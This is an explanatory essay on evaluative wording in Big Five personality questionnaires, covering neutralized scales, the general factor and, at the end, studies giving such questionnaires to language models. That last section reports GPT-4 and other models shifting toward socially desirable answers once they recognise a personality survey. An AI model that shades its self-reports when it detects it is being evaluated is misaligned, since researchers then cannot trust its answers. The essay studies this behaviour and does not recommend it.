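The controlled figure of 0.29 for NB5I emotional stability is probably a misprint. The scale's correlations with other measures in the study imply a value of about 0.48.

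A researcher using the BFI-2 might conclude that kindness is an important part of a satisfying life, but would find little support for that conclusion in the same people's answers to the NB5I. The difference could come from people like Jack Enhancer, who describe themselves as kind and their lives as good. Their answers would make a standard agreeableness scale correlate with a satisfaction scale even if kindness had no effect on satisfaction.

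The partial correlations imply that BFI-2 agreeableness correlates at about 0.51 with the evaluative factor, and life satisfaction correlates with that factor at 0.56. The product, 0.29, is the estimated part of the 0.43 correlation between agreeableness and life satisfaction that runs through the evaluative factor. Subtracting it leaves 0.14, close to the 0.11 measured with the NB5I. Rewriting the items and adjusting the scores give nearly the same correlation for agreeableness, which suggests that the neutral scale has lost little that matters for life satisfaction other than evaluative content.

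The agreement between the two methods doesn't show that the 0.29 is bias, because the evaluative factor contains whatever the standard scales have in common. If a real general trait makes people both kinder and happier, the adjustment removes its effect too. Discriminant validity also depends on whether theory predicts that the traits are related. Anyone who thinks that kindness earns people friends, and that friends make life better, could take the 0.43 as a real relationship that the measure yielding 0.11 failed to detect.

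The results for self-esteem fit the evaluative account for agreeableness but again raise doubts about extraversion. BFI-2 agreeableness correlated with self-esteem at 0.34, which fell to 0.01 after controlling for the evaluative factor, close to the −0.01 for NB5I agreeableness. BFI-2 extraversion, however, still correlated at 0.34 after the same control, compared with 0.05 for the NB5I. The English extraversion items seem to have lost some content related to confidence that the evaluative factor doesn't cover. In the Swedish sample, the controlled correlations were much closer, at 0.27 for the popular markers and 0.21 for the NB5I.

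### Predicting what people do

When people rate their life satisfaction or self-esteem, they judge how good their life is or how good they are. Reports of specific behaviour leave less room for such judgement, and Bäckström and colleagues used these reports as criteria in their 2014 study. They compared an original questionnaire with a neutralized version on three sets of self-rated behaviours. The two versions predicted the behaviours about equally well, so their criterion validity was similar, but the original was more strongly related to how desirable the behaviours were.

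The two findings are compatible because self-enhancement can raise some correlations and lower others. Suppose extraverts both cheer up their friends and interrupt people. People who self-enhance will overstate how often they cheer others up and understate how often they interrupt. A flattering extraversion scale will also overstate their extraversion, so its scores will correlate too strongly with cheering people up and too weakly with interrupting. These errors may cancel when averaged over many behaviours, so the flattering scale predicts about as well as the neutral one, but for partly different reasons.

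Similar criterion validity is good evidence that rewriting did not remove most of the trait content. If items like "Have a need to help others" no longer measured agreeableness, they should have been clearly worse at predicting helpful behaviour. But two scales can predict equally well without measuring the same thing. The 2014 questionnaire was also a predecessor of the NB5I, so its results don't show that the English extraversion items still measure extraversion.

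The behaviours were also self-rated. The 2014 study took some of its criteria from a list of everyday acts, and the Lund group later pointed out that such lists contain items like "He paid his bills on time." Respondents can answer that item too favourably, just as they can a trait item. The study therefore shows that neutral scales predict what people say they do, which is a weaker result than predicting what they do. The group also collected reports by mobile phone several times a day, partly to test whether people who rate themselves favourably also rate their everyday behaviour that way. Bäckström had not finished analysing those data when the project's final report came out.

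Work on less evaluative questionnaires has since spread beyond Lund. At Deakin University in Australia, Wood, Anglim and Horwood compared structure and criterion validity in *A less evaluative measure of Big Five personality* (2022). Their *Less Evaluative Measures of Personality in Job Applicant Contexts* (2023) examined job applications, where people have the most reason to describe themselves favorably.

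### Praise and competence

A flattering item may describe a skill, and making the item less flattering may also remove the skill. *Five-Factor Personality Inventories Have a Competence-Related Higher-Order Factor Due to Item Phrasing* suggests how often this could happen. The Lund researchers asked groups of about 30 laypeople whether each item in a standard questionnaire described how competent a person is. A majority said yes for 46% of the items in the IPIP-300, 51% in the NEO-PI-R and 52% in the BFI-2. The researchers, acting as expert raters, put the share at about a third.

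The two groups sometimes disagreed almost completely. All the experts classed "Like to solve complex problems" as an attitude, while 93% of the laypeople thought it described competence. 84% of the laypeople also thought "Feel sympathy for those who are worse off than myself" described competence. Sympathy is admirable but not really a skill, so some laypeople may have been judging whether the item described a good person. If so, their competence ratings partly measure how favorably an item describes someone.

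The experts' stricter sorting gave a clearer contrast. In the BFI-2, the first principal component explained 34% of the variance across 21 competence items and 25% across 20 other items. In the IPIP-300, with data from 397,313 people, the corresponding shares were 26% across 22 facets and 20% across 27. The numbers of variables differ too little to explain these gaps, so items about how well people do things strengthen the general factor.

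References to competence are not the only source of the general factor. For a more controlled comparison, the researchers paired each item of the IPIP-100 with one of similar content, so that only one item in each pair referred to competence. When 200 people answered both sets, the first components of the two sets correlated at 0.94. People who described themselves as generally competent thus strongly tended to describe themselves favourably on the items that didn't mention competence.

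A fourth study compared the general factor of the IPIP-300 with that of a questionnaire about work skills such as teamwork and innovation. The two factors correlated at 0.84, although the combined model fitted poorly. When the general factors were controlled for, only three of the six skills were still related to the trait they supposedly belonged to.

The researchers conclude that competence items probably prompt evaluative responses. They expect neutralization to weaken the competence factor, because competence is generally desirable, and they recommend it for that purpose. They argue that removing competence items without neutralizing the rest would not be enough, since items such as "Am often happy" are flattering without describing a skill. They also suggest asking about tendencies, for example whether people tend to organize things rather than whether they are organized.

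The researchers did not test whether the rewritten items contain less competence than the originals. The desirability ratings of the Swedish NB5I suggest that the answer varies by facet. For cheerfulness, rewriting reduced the items' average from 1.91 points above neutral to 0.22, which was possible without changing any content about skill. For self-efficacy, the average fell from 2.09 to 0.91. Self-efficacy is confidence in one's ability to succeed, so a fully neutral item could hardly describe much of it. Desirability and competence probably went together in that facet, and the items may have had to stay somewhat desirable to keep the facet recognizable.

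Separating competence from desirability would require items in which the two conflict, like Peabody's crossed words. For example, "Can lie convincingly" describes a skill but is not very flattering. If people who agree with flattering items also claim such skills, competence is part of the general factor. If they deny them, desirability is the better explanation. The item pairs in the 2020 study varied competence but did not hold desirability constant.

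### People at the extremes

Another objection is that neutral items measure people with average trait levels well but those with extreme levels badly. Bäckström and Björklund replied by questioning the precision of popular items. The objection is also only partly correct about where precision is lost.

For example, a simple agree-or-disagree item gives information about a person's trait level in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the person agrees. Suppose the odds of agreeing quadruple with each standard deviation increase in the trait. An average person agrees with the neutral item half the time and with the popular item four times out of five.

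| Person's trait level | *p*(1 − *p*), neutral item | *p*(1 − *p*), popular item |
|---|---|---|
| Two standard deviations below average | 0.055 | 0.160 |
| Average | 0.250 | 0.160 |
| Two standard deviations above average | 0.055 | 0.015 |

The neutral item gives less than a quarter as much information about people at either extreme of the trait as about an average person. The popular item gives even less about people at the high end, because nearly all of them agree with it. Making it neutral therefore reduces precision for low scorers and increases it for average and high scorers. The change might make it harder for a clinician to detect severe disorganization, but it would help someone comparing very orderly people. The difference is smaller with graded scales, because each step on the scale can separate people at a different level of the trait.

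The Lund researchers later made a similar point in reply to critics who said that neutralization leaves less room for low scores and reduces variability. They noted that variability had not decreased in their 2014 data, and that mean ratings near the midpoint leave room in both directions, for introverts as well as extraverts. Bäckström reports a roughly normal distribution of ratings for the NB5I, which supports this. However, extreme scores may still be imprecise. Checking their precision would require an analysis of measurement error at each trait level, and a questionnaire could still include a few items aimed at each extreme.

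### Neutral items in another language

Translators commonly check a translated questionnaire by having someone translate it back into the original language. The Lund group did this for the standard questionnaires in its 2013 study. Back-translation can reveal whether the described behaviour has changed, but not whether an item sounds more or less flattering. The item "Feel at ease even with being alone" is neutral only where people think neither well nor badly of solitude.

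The group adjusts the items separately for each language, which keeps them neutral but makes scores less comparable across languages. If Swedes really were more orderly than Americans on average, item writers who moved both means to the midpoint would hide the difference. To move the means, they might also have to describe slightly different behaviour in each country.

Such drift seems to be a practical problem, since the Swedish NB5I extraversion scale agreed with the standard markers much better than the English one did. Bäckström reported in 2015 that German and Chinese versions were also in development. Each new version needs its own evidence that it still measures the five traits, because a mean at the midpoint doesn't show that it does.

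## Whether the removed evaluation is error or personality

Even if a neutral scale measures its trait as well as the original did, it remains unclear what else the original measured. The Lund group studies this extra part with the evaluative difference score. Jack Enhancer, who rates himself higher when an item sounds good, would score high, and Jill Fair would score near zero. Personality researchers can discard the score if it reflects only a habit of answering, but if it also reflects how people behave, discarding it loses information about them.

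### What the subtraction isolates

Bäckström and Björklund examined the score in three studies in a 2014 paper subtitled *The nature of the evaluative factor*. They subtracted each trait's score on the neutral version from its score on the original and found that one general factor could represent the five differences. Scores on this factor were related to scores on social desirability measures. Models with the factor beside the Big Five fitted as well as models with it above them, so it was again impossible to tell from model fit whether the factor was a response to wording or a broader trait.

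The score is imprecise, with an alpha of 0.58 in the 2020 data. If the researchers calculated alpha from the five trait differences, those differences correlated at only about 0.22 on average. Such imprecision is hard to avoid because subtracting one version's score from the other's cancels most of the stable variance but none of the error. For example, if two versions of a scale each have a reliability of 0.90 and correlate at 0.80, the reliability of their difference is (0.90 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80), or 0.50.

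*The Properties and Utility of Less Evaluative Personality Scales* cites earlier evidence that the score correlates at about 0.90 with a latent evaluative factor estimated statistically from several measures. But a score with a reliability of 0.58 can't correlate above √0.58, or 0.76, with anything that doesn't share its errors. Either the earlier score was more reliable, or the latent factor included the same errors.

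Under the enhancement model, a more precise score could isolate enhancement from content that belongs to a single trait. If the weight of enhancement falls from 0.52 in the original scales to 0.30 in the neutral ones, the difference between them, summed over five scales, contains 5 × 0.22 = 1.10 units of enhancement, with a variance of 1.21. If each scale also loses 0.10 of the weight of its own trait, the variances of these losses add up to only 5 × 0.10² = 0.05, because the five traits' lost pieces are independent, so they hardly affect the total.

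Content that all five traits share does affect the score. If the rewriting had instead lowered the weight of a real general trait by 0.22 in every scale, the difference would again have a variance of 1.21. The score can separate what was common to the scales from what was specific to each, but it can't separate flattery from a general trait. Researchers need evidence from outside the questionnaire to do that.

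### Four readings of the evaluative factor

Anusic and colleagues (2009) called the factor "halo", meaning a general favourable bias in a rater's answers. Leising, Scherbaum and colleagues (2015) start from the rater's attitude towards the person described. They expect a rater who likes that person to choose positive terms and avoid negative ones. In a self-rating, the attitude is towards oneself.

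Biderman and colleagues favour affect, a person's usual level of good or bad feeling. In their 2018 analysis, people who scored high on the evaluative factors reported more self-esteem and positive feeling, and less depression and negative feeling. Van der Linden, Dunkel and their colleagues hold that the general factor is social effectiveness, meaning the knowledge, ability and motivation to behave in ways that other people value.

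| Reading | What a high score reflects | Would acquaintances notice it? | Would it predict outcomes that others record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halo | A habit of favourable rating | No | No |
| Liking | A good opinion of oneself | Perhaps, as confidence | Where confidence helps |
| Affect | Good mood | Partly | Slightly |
| Social effectiveness | Skill and willingness to behave well | Yes | Yes |

The Lund researchers take a position between the first two. They think some people use an item's evaluative content, perhaps unintentionally, to present themselves as meeting society's norms, which they can do without liking themselves. In their 2020 data, self-esteem correlated 0.64 with the evaluative factor, which suggests that the two overlap considerably, though both come from self-ratings.

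### What acquaintances see

In the second of the 2014 studies, self-ratings and peer ratings both contained an evaluative factor, but the two factors did not correlate. People who rated themselves higher on flattering items were not especially likely to get higher ratings from their friends on those items. This counts against interpreting the factor as social effectiveness, because other people should notice how socially effective someone is.

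Bäckström also reports that people who gave themselves high scores tended to give others high scores. Self-promotion can't easily explain this, because flattering a friend would not make the rater look better. A general habit of rating favourably or a cheerful mood explains it better. Liking explains it only if people who think well of themselves also think well of others.

The low reliability of difference scores weakens the evidence from peers. If the score had a reliability of 0.58 in both self-ratings and peer ratings, a true correlation of 0.30 would appear as about 0.17, and a study would need about 270 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it. However, the halo research supports the same conclusion as the peer evidence without using rewritten items. According to Replication Index, whose author Schimmack worked on the 2009 halo study, DeYoung found in 2006 that other observers do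 not share the evaluative part of a person's self-ratings, and the halo study replicated this in several data sets. Schimmack strongly opposes the general factor, but the finding comes from a different method.

Saucier and colleagues' German data seem to contradict it, since self-ratings and acquaintances' ratings agreed at 0.44 on the most evaluative words. But those words also describe behaviour, so two people can agree that someone is reliable because they have both seen him arrive on time. The difference score, by contrast, removes most of the descriptive content that the two versions share.

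Kallio Strand, Bäckström and Björklund (2021), in *Accounting for the evaluative factor in self-ratings provides a more accurate estimate*, related self-ratings and peer ratings of personality to well-being in 219 people. The evaluative factor in self-ratings explained more of the variance in well-being than all Big Five traits combined. The evaluative factor in peer ratings had no unique relation to well-being. If good character improved well-being and peers could see that character, the peer ratings should have helped to predict well-being.

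But the participants rated their own well-being, so a habit of rating oneself favourably could have raised both their trait scores and their reported happiness. Liking oneself or being in a good mood would have the same effect. The study is therefore evidence against a visible general trait, but it can't distinguish among the other three readings.

### Eighteen days of behaviour

If the general factor is a real tendency to be kind, orderly, calm, sociable and curious, people who score high on it should behave in each of these ways more often. Bäckström and Björklund (2021) tested this frequency hypothesis in *Is the General Factor of Personality really related to frequency of agreeable … behavior?* For 18 consecutive days, 108 students answered questions on their mobile phones about concrete behaviours. Big Five experts had rated each behaviour as typical of one trait, and the researchers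 had phrased the questions to be easy to interpret.

The reported behaviours correlated with the students' Big Five ratings, but there was little evidence that students high on the general factor behaved in these ways more often. Worthless behaviour reports would not explain the second result, because they would not have correlated with the Big Five ratings either.

With 108 people, though, the study could reliably detect only fairly large effects. It had an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.27 but only about a one in three chance of detecting one of 0.15, so it could have missed a weak general tendency.

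Bäckström and Björklund (2021), in *Socially desirable responding in experience sampling*, warn that people can also flatter themselves in reports made by phone, and recommend careful phrasing. In this case, self-flattery would have worked against their conclusion, because students like Jack would have overstated both their traits and their good deeds, making the general factor appear to predict behaviour.

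Someone who interprets the general factor as social effectiveness can reply that social skill is different from how often a person acts sociably. An effective person may talk less at a funeral and more at a party, and a count of sociable acts would miss that adjustment. But anyone who makes this reply gives up the claim that people high on the general factor do more of everything good.

Pelt, van der Linden and colleagues looked at effectiveness more directly in *The General Factor of Personality and daily social experiences* (2020). They used a Berlin diary study in which 1,223 people (86% women) reported on their days for up to a month, describing their dealings with a friend, a relative and, if they had one, a partner. A subsample of 970 also rated the impression they had made on others, for example how competent, ethical or attractive they had seemed.

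| Daily report, averaged for each person | Correlation with the general factor |
|---|---|
| Impression made on others | 0.45 |
| Quality of relationships | 0.33 |
| Number of conflicts | −0.08 |

Pelt and colleagues take all three results as support for social effectiveness. But the correlation is strongest when people judge how well they came across and weakest when they report whether a conflict occurred, and enhancement would produce the same order. Measurement noise doesn't explain the weak result for conflicts, because the averaged reports had a reliability of 0.88. Agreeableness alone predicted conflicts slightly better, at −0.12.

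Another of their findings is harder to attribute to a constant habit of favourable rating, because it comes from comparing each person's days with that person's own average. On days with a conflict, self-esteem fell by about 0.24 points on a five-point scale for someone one standard deviation below average on the general factor, and by about 0.18 for someone one standard deviation above. The difference is small, and emotional stability could explain it without a general trait, since calm people recover more easily from arguments. Pelt and colleagues acknowledge that they relied entirely on self-reports and recommend adding reports from other people.

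### Work ratings and grades

The best evidence that the evaluative factor has some substance comes from the Lund group itself. In the third study of 2014, superiors gave higher performance ratings to people who evaluated themselves positively, and the factor predicted performance beyond the Big Five. Bäckström and Björklund conclude that the factor has a substantive component. Bäckström suggests more cautiously that others may perceive high scorers as behaving differently in some contexts.

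This finding conflicts with a pure halo interpretation. A post on Replication Index about self-esteem argues that a real self-evaluation should predict the outcomes of high self-esteem, while a rating bias should not predict life outcomes. Confident employees may persist longer, or they may persuade their superiors that they are doing well. Ratings by superiors can't distinguish these explanations, because halo can bias those ratings too.

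The regression result should be interpreted with care. In their Lund bachelor's thesis, *Personlighet och den evaluativa faktorn som prediktorer för arbetsprestation*, Risberg and Lemel (2011) gave both kinds of item to telemarketers. The difference score did not correlate significantly with performance, but it became significant in a multiple regression, which estimates each predictor's contribution with the others held constant.

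That pattern can arise without any evaluation. Suppose that an original and a neutral extraversion scale measure the same trait equally well, correlate at 0.80, and each correlate at 0.30 with sales. The difference between them is uncorrelated with sales. But if the neutral scale is already in the regression, adding the difference is equivalent to adding the original scale, and two imperfect measures of extraversion predict sales better than one. The difference then gets a positive weight of about 0.1, or a negative weight if the original scale is in the regression instead. Bäckström's description of the 2014 study implies that the relation existed even before he controlled for the Big Five, when this artefact would not produce one.

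Other research on social desirability and work performance is mixed. The Lund researchers cite one study in which desirability predicted worse performance after controlling for personality, and others in which the relation was weak.

Grades are less influenced by a superior's impression. Biderman and colleagues obtained students' official grade averages and estimated an evaluation factor from three questionnaires.

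| Questionnaire | Students | Evaluation factor and grades | Conscientiousness scale and grades | Evaluation factor and conscientiousness scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEO-FFI-3 | 1,377 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| HEXACO-60 | 763 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Big Five Inventory-2 | 916 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.74 |

The factor also predicted grades when the researchers entered all the trait factors alongside it. It accounts for at most about 4% of the variance in grades, but if it were only a habit of giving favourable ratings, it should account for none.

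In the Big Five Inventory-2, the ordinary conscientiousness scale correlated more strongly with the evaluation factor than with the model's own conscientiousness factor (0.71), so the evaluation factor may contain a good deal of real diligence. Holding the ordinary scale constant reduces the evaluation factor's correlation with grades to 0.05 or less in all three samples (last column). The factor therefore adds little to what universities could learn from the scale alone. Diligence may explain why the factor predicts grades, but this result doesn't establish that, because the scale also contains praise.

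Affect is a weaker explanation of these figures than Biderman and colleagues suggest. They argue that positive feelings help students engage with their studies, and cite a meta-analysis that found correlations with grades of 0.11 for optimism and 0.09 for self-esteem. Both are smaller than the correlations for the evaluation factor, which would be surprising if the factor mainly measured good feeling.

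### Effectiveness without a general trait

Researchers who interpret the general factor as social effectiveness report much stronger relations between the two. In *Evidence for the general factor of personality as social-effectiveness*, Dunkel and van der Linden (2014) found that composite measures of the two shared over half their variance, even after controlling for socially desirable responding. In *Self-report based General Factor of Personality*, Dunkel, van der Linden and colleagues (2016) compared three possible sources of the general factor and found that each contributed: desirable responding, positive self-evaluation and social effectiveness as rated by others.

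These results count against the view that general factor scores are nothing but self-flattery, because ratings by others can't come from a person's own wish to look good. However, general factor scores come from standard scales, which measure traits as well as evaluation. The scores can therefore predict social success because sociability, kindness and calm each help a little, even if nothing links these traits to one another. If five independent traits each correlate at 0.25 with rated effectiveness, their sum correlates with it at 5 × 0.25 / √5, or 0.56.

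This also explains how the general factor can predict popularity while the evaluative factors in self-ratings and peer ratings are unrelated. The Lund results do not fit well with the idea that a single disposition to be effective links the traits. If that disposition survived the rewriting of the items, the neutral scales should still correlate. If the rewriting removed it, the difference score should contain it, and acquaintances should notice it.

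### Truthful answers from good people

The best reply for the substantive reading is that people consider honesty, patience and reliability desirable because these qualities benefit others. A person of good character can therefore truthfully agree with many flattering statements. If so, rewriting "Love to help others" as a need may remove information about good character along with the praise.

The close match between items' desirability and their loadings on the general factor is consistent with this view. If some people really are disposed to do what others value, the most valued behaviours should be the best signs of that disposition. The enhancement account predicts the same match, so correlations between desirability ratings and loadings can't distinguish between the two accounts.

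Several researchers accept the label "social desirability" and still regard the factor as part of personality. Pelt's doctoral thesis (2019) treats it as a stable construct connected with better relationships. Perinelli (2026) reviews research that treats social desirability as a trait with value of its own. One version of this idea equates impression management with self-control in social situations, since a person who can adjust answers to please a reader may also know how to get along with colleagues.

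The reply works well against the claim that desirable answers are usually false. It is a weaker defence of one general trait, because good character should be visible in how people treat others. The peer ratings and the phone study gave little sign of that, although neither was precise enough to exclude a modest effect. In the test by Bäckström and colleagues, neutralized items also predicted self-rated behaviours about as well as the originals did. A defender could still point to rare and costly conduct, such as returning money that nobody would miss. Friends seldom see it, and few students would have reason to report it in 18 days.

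The Lund researchers themselves wrote in 2020 that whether the evaluative factor has trait-like content was still an open question. They allowed that employers may want evaluative items if they aim to choose productive applicants, and suggested measuring evaluation separately, alongside neutral traits.

### Changing the motive instead of the wording

Van der Linden and colleagues objected directly to the rewriting experiments on the grounds that the general factor shrinks but does not disappear. The diary paper by Pelt and colleagues mentions desirable responding as a rival explanation but cites no Lund paper. *The motivation and opportunity for socially desirable responding* (Pelt, van der Linden and Born, 2019) comes closer to an experimental reply, because it tested whether conditions that encourage or limit flattering answers alter the general factor.

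Pelt and colleagues used data from 3,980 assessment candidates, matched on gender, age and education. Candidates took the questionnaire either for selection or for their own development, and either rated statements on a graded scale or had to choose between them. Mean scores differed, but the general factor was highly similar across the four groups. Pelt and colleagues conclude that pressure to distort answers has little influence on what the traits have in common.

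The comparison between selection and development doesn't contradict the enhancement model. If having a job at stake makes every candidate exaggerate by the same amount, mean scores rise but the correlations stay the same, because correlations depend on differences between people. People like Jack may flatter themselves in both settings.

The comparison of formats is a more serious challenge. Forced-choice questionnaires usually pair statements that sound about equally good, so a respondent who wants to look good has no reason to prefer either one. If the pairs were well matched, enhancement should have affected those answers much less, and the general factor should have been clearly weaker. Its persistence would then suggest a cause other than flattering wording, though respondents could still choose the better-sounding statement if the pairs were poorly matched.

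## Personality questionnaires given to language models

People who answer two versions of an item may remember their first answer. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, normally start each conversation without a record of earlier ones, so researchers can give one model the same questionnaire many times and change only the instructions or the wording. That would make language models convenient subjects for testing whether evaluative wording creates a general factor, but most studies of them have been about other questions.

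### Models, personas and activations

A factor summarizes how scores vary together, so its meaning depends on what varies. In the Lund studies, people varied. Studies of language models differ on this point, and the same word "factor" can refer to quite different things:

| What varies | What counts as one respondent | What a general factor would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Models | One model giving its default answers | Models that describe themselves as kind also describe themselves as orderly and calm |
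| Personas | One character played by a single model | When a model plays a kind character, its answers also make that character orderly and calm |
| Activations | One text processed by a single model | The numbers a model computes internally are similar for kindness, order and calm |

A general factor can appear across the personas a model plays without appearing across models, and vice versa. Suppose that every model, when playing a kind character, also answers as if that character were tidy. Each model would then show a general factor across its personas. But if all the models had the same default profile, there would be no differences between them and hence no factor across models. Conversely, models might differ in how readily they accept flattering statements by default, while each of them faithfully plays a character who is kind, messy and anxious. There could then be a general factor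 across models but not across personas.

*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) studied simulated people and found that, in four models, items from the Big Five Inventory grouped by trait. For example, "Is talkative" grouped with "Is reserved", and "Does a thorough job" with "Can be somewhat careless". These groupings recurred in almost every resample of the data. The simulated people therefore had recognizable traits, but five distinct groups of items can still correlate with one another, as they do in humans.

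*Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations* (2025) reports five factors for adjectives across simulated people: introversion, assertiveness, dishonesty, unconventionality and provincialism. None explained more than 5% of the variance, which doesn't look like a single good-versus-bad dimension. However, if the researchers rotated the axes, as is usual, the rotation would have spread any such dimension over several factors.

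Studies of activations examine processing within a single model. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026), for example, uses the Big Five Inventory-2 to study how a model represents traits internally. A link between two traits found this way does not show whether those traits vary together across models.

### Twenty questions at once

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave a 100-item Big Five questionnaire to eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They split it into batches and started a new session for each, so a model had access only to the questions in that batch. When the batches grew from one question to 20, GPT-4's average scores moved in the socially desirable direction on all five traits.

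| Trait | One question at a time | 20 questions at a time | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | 1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | 1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | 0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | 1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

The average change was 1.20 human standard deviations. With batches of ten, it was 1.06 for GPT-4 and 0.98 for Llama 3 but only 0.18 for the older Llama 2.

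Salecha and colleagues attribute the change to the models recognizing the test. Given five random questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified them as part of a personality survey more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was completing such a survey shifted its answers about as much as presenting five questions together, even when it saw only a single question. The single-question result helps support their explanation, because a longer list could change answers for reasons unrelated to evaluation.

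In the terms of the Lund account, GPT-4 answered more like Jill Fair when it saw one question and more like Jack Enhancer when it saw 20. The account also implies that the shift should be large on flattering items and small on neutral ones. Salecha and colleagues did not test this. They cite the less evaluative questionnaire by Wood, Anglim and Horwood to support the point that most Big Five items are evaluative, but they gave the models standard items, paraphrases and reversed versions.

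Paraphrasing the items left the bias at a similar level. Salecha and colleagues changed the wording but kept the meaning to check whether the models were repeating memorized answers to well-known items. For example, "Love to help others" could be paraphrased as "Get great pleasure from helping people", which shares hardly any words with the original but is just as flattering to agree with. Evaluative neutralization instead changes how good an answer sounds, as in the Lund students' "Have a need to help others". If flattering wording causes the bias, equally flattering paraphrases should produce it too. The result is therefore what the evaluative account predicts, and it is not evidence that neutralized items would fail.

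Reversing the items had a larger effect. GPT-4's average shift was 0.76 points when every item described the high end of its trait and 0.37 points when every item described the low end. A habit of agreeing could explain part of this difference, because agreeing moves most scores in the desirable direction when items describe the high end and in the opposite direction when they describe the low end. If the effects of this habit and of desirability add together, averaging the two versions cancels the habit and leaves about 0.57 points for desirability. This estimate is rough because the reversed items contained negations, which language models handle unreliably.

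The models in that study are now old, but newer ones also have high averages. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* compares GPT-5's average scores over 20 administrations with human norms. GPT-5 scored about 1.6 human standard deviations above the human mean on conscientiousness, 1.1 above on openness, 0.8 above on agreeableness, 0.1 below on extraversion and 1.1 below on neuroticism. GPT-4o was also close to the human mean on extraversion, while GPT-3.5-turbo was well above it.

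A uniform preference for flattering answers would have raised extraversion scores too. Extraversion may be an exception because many of its items are about parties and company, which a chatbot doesn't have. High averages on the other traits are also ambiguous, as item popularity is in people, because a flattering answer can also be true. Developers train these models to be careful and considerate, so some of the flattering answers may accurately describe what the models do.

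### A shift in the average is not a correlation

Even a very large shift towards desirable answers doesn't by itself create a general factor. The shift affects the correlations only if it is larger for some respondents than for others, so job candidates who all exaggerate equally would leave them unchanged.

Suppose that five trait scores are independent, each with a variance of 1. A respondent then adds a personal amount to all five in the desirable direction. If these amounts have a standard deviation of *s* across respondents and are unrelated to the traits, each score has a variance of 1 + *s*², and any two scores share *s*². Their correlation is therefore

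*s*² / (1 + *s*²).

The average amount doesn't appear in this formula at all.

| Average shift | Spread of the shift across respondents, *s* | Correlation between traits |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.08 |
| 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.26 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.26 |

GPT-4's shift of 1.2 standard deviations is compatible with any of the first three rows. The eight models in the 2024 study shifted by different amounts, and such variation could produce a factor across models. But eight models from four developers are far too few to estimate one.

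Studies that use language models in place of human samples face the same problem. In *Large language models as psychometric laboratories?*, Carpi and De Vincenzo (2026) argue that simulated answers must reproduce how human scores vary and how the traits relate to one another, as well as produce plausible scores.

### Fifty models and 45 questionnaires

Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues looked directly for a factor across models in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026). They gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on personality, emotion, thinking style, values, relationships and well-being. Each request contained one item with its response scale and asked for a single number. The main analysis used a prompt that left open who should answer.

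For each questionnaire, Plisiecki and colleagues found the dimensions along which the models' answers differed and kept the first. They weighted each model's answers by the items' loadings on that dimension and added them up to get one summary score per model and questionnaire. They then standardized the 45 summaries and extracted the principal components.

The summaries shared a strong common dimension. The first component explained 47.1% of their variance, the second 12.0% and the third 6.8%. If the 45 summaries had been unrelated, the first component would have explained only about 8% in a sample of 50 models. By the earlier formula for equal correlations, (1 + 44*r*) / 45, a share of 47.1% corresponds to a typical correlation of about 0.46 between questionnaires, ignoring sign.

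The component accounts for 47.1% of the variance in the questionnaire summaries, but its share of the variance in the original answers must be smaller, because each summary contains only the dimension that varied most within its questionnaire. That dimension covered about 30% of the variance in answers to the Big Five Inventory-2 and about 29% for the HEXACO. The summaries also can't show whether the five traits correlate across models, because the one for the Big Five Inventory-2 mixes all 60 items.

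The sign of each summary is arbitrary. Multiplying all the loadings of a factor by −1 fits the answers equally well, so a summary of an anxiety questionnaire may run from calm to anxious or from anxious to calm. Reversing a summary doesn't change the 47.1% of variance explained. But because the sign is arbitrary, a strong correlation with the component, such as 0.929 for the HEXACO, doesn't show whether models at one end appear honest and kind. Plisiecki and colleagues had to return to the individual items to find that out.

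### What the component contains

For each item, Plisiecki and colleagues calculated the correlation between the models' answers and their scores on the component. Three psychology students, who did not know the hypothesis, then rated 300 items on six properties. They judged social desirability by how favourably agreement would portray a person, and inner-life content by how far the item concerned subjective states and lived experience. The researchers could relate the ratings to the correlations for 289 of these items.

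| Rated property | Simple correlation | Weight with all six properties together | 95% interval of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social desirability | −0.385 | −0.406 | −0.653 to −0.159 |
| Inner-life content | 0.225 | 0.233 | 0.054 to 0.413 |
| Observable behaviour | −0.227 | −0.093 | −0.257 to 0.072 |
| Pleasantness | −0.316 | 0.033 | −0.119 to 0.184 |
| Beliefs about others or the world | −0.052 | 0.036 | −0.126 to 0.199 |
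| Dependence on human life | −0.031 | −0.011 | −0.127 to 0.106 |

Models that scored higher on the component tended to agree more with statements about inner experience and less with flattering ones. GPT-5.4-Pro scored lowest, and Command-R7B, a small model from Cohere, scored highest.

The effect of pleasantness almost disappeared once desirability was controlled for. The two properties differ, since a private struggle can be unpleasant without being shameful to admit. The result suggests that the component depends more on how an answer would look to others than on how pleasant the described state would be, although the two ratings are correlated enough to make their separate weights imprecise.

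Desirability is thus only part of the component. In the human self-ratings that Saucier and colleagues analysed, adjectives' loadings on the first factor correlated at 0.94 or more with their desirability. Here the corresponding correlation is 0.385 in absolute value. The materials differ, and answers to full items from many questionnaires are noisier than loadings on single adjectives. However, the students' averaged desirability ratings had a reliability of 0.87, so noise in the ratings explains little of the gap. Individual items also break the pattern. "I consider the people I work with to be my friends" sounds favourable, but agreement with it was strongly associated with the undesirable end of the component (0.81). For a language model, agreeing with this item also means claiming to have a human life.

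Together, the six properties explained 22.1% of the variance in the items' correlations with the component, after a transformation that makes correlations easier to analyse. This figure describes differences between items, so it doesn't mean that desirability and inner life explain 22.1% of the differences between models.

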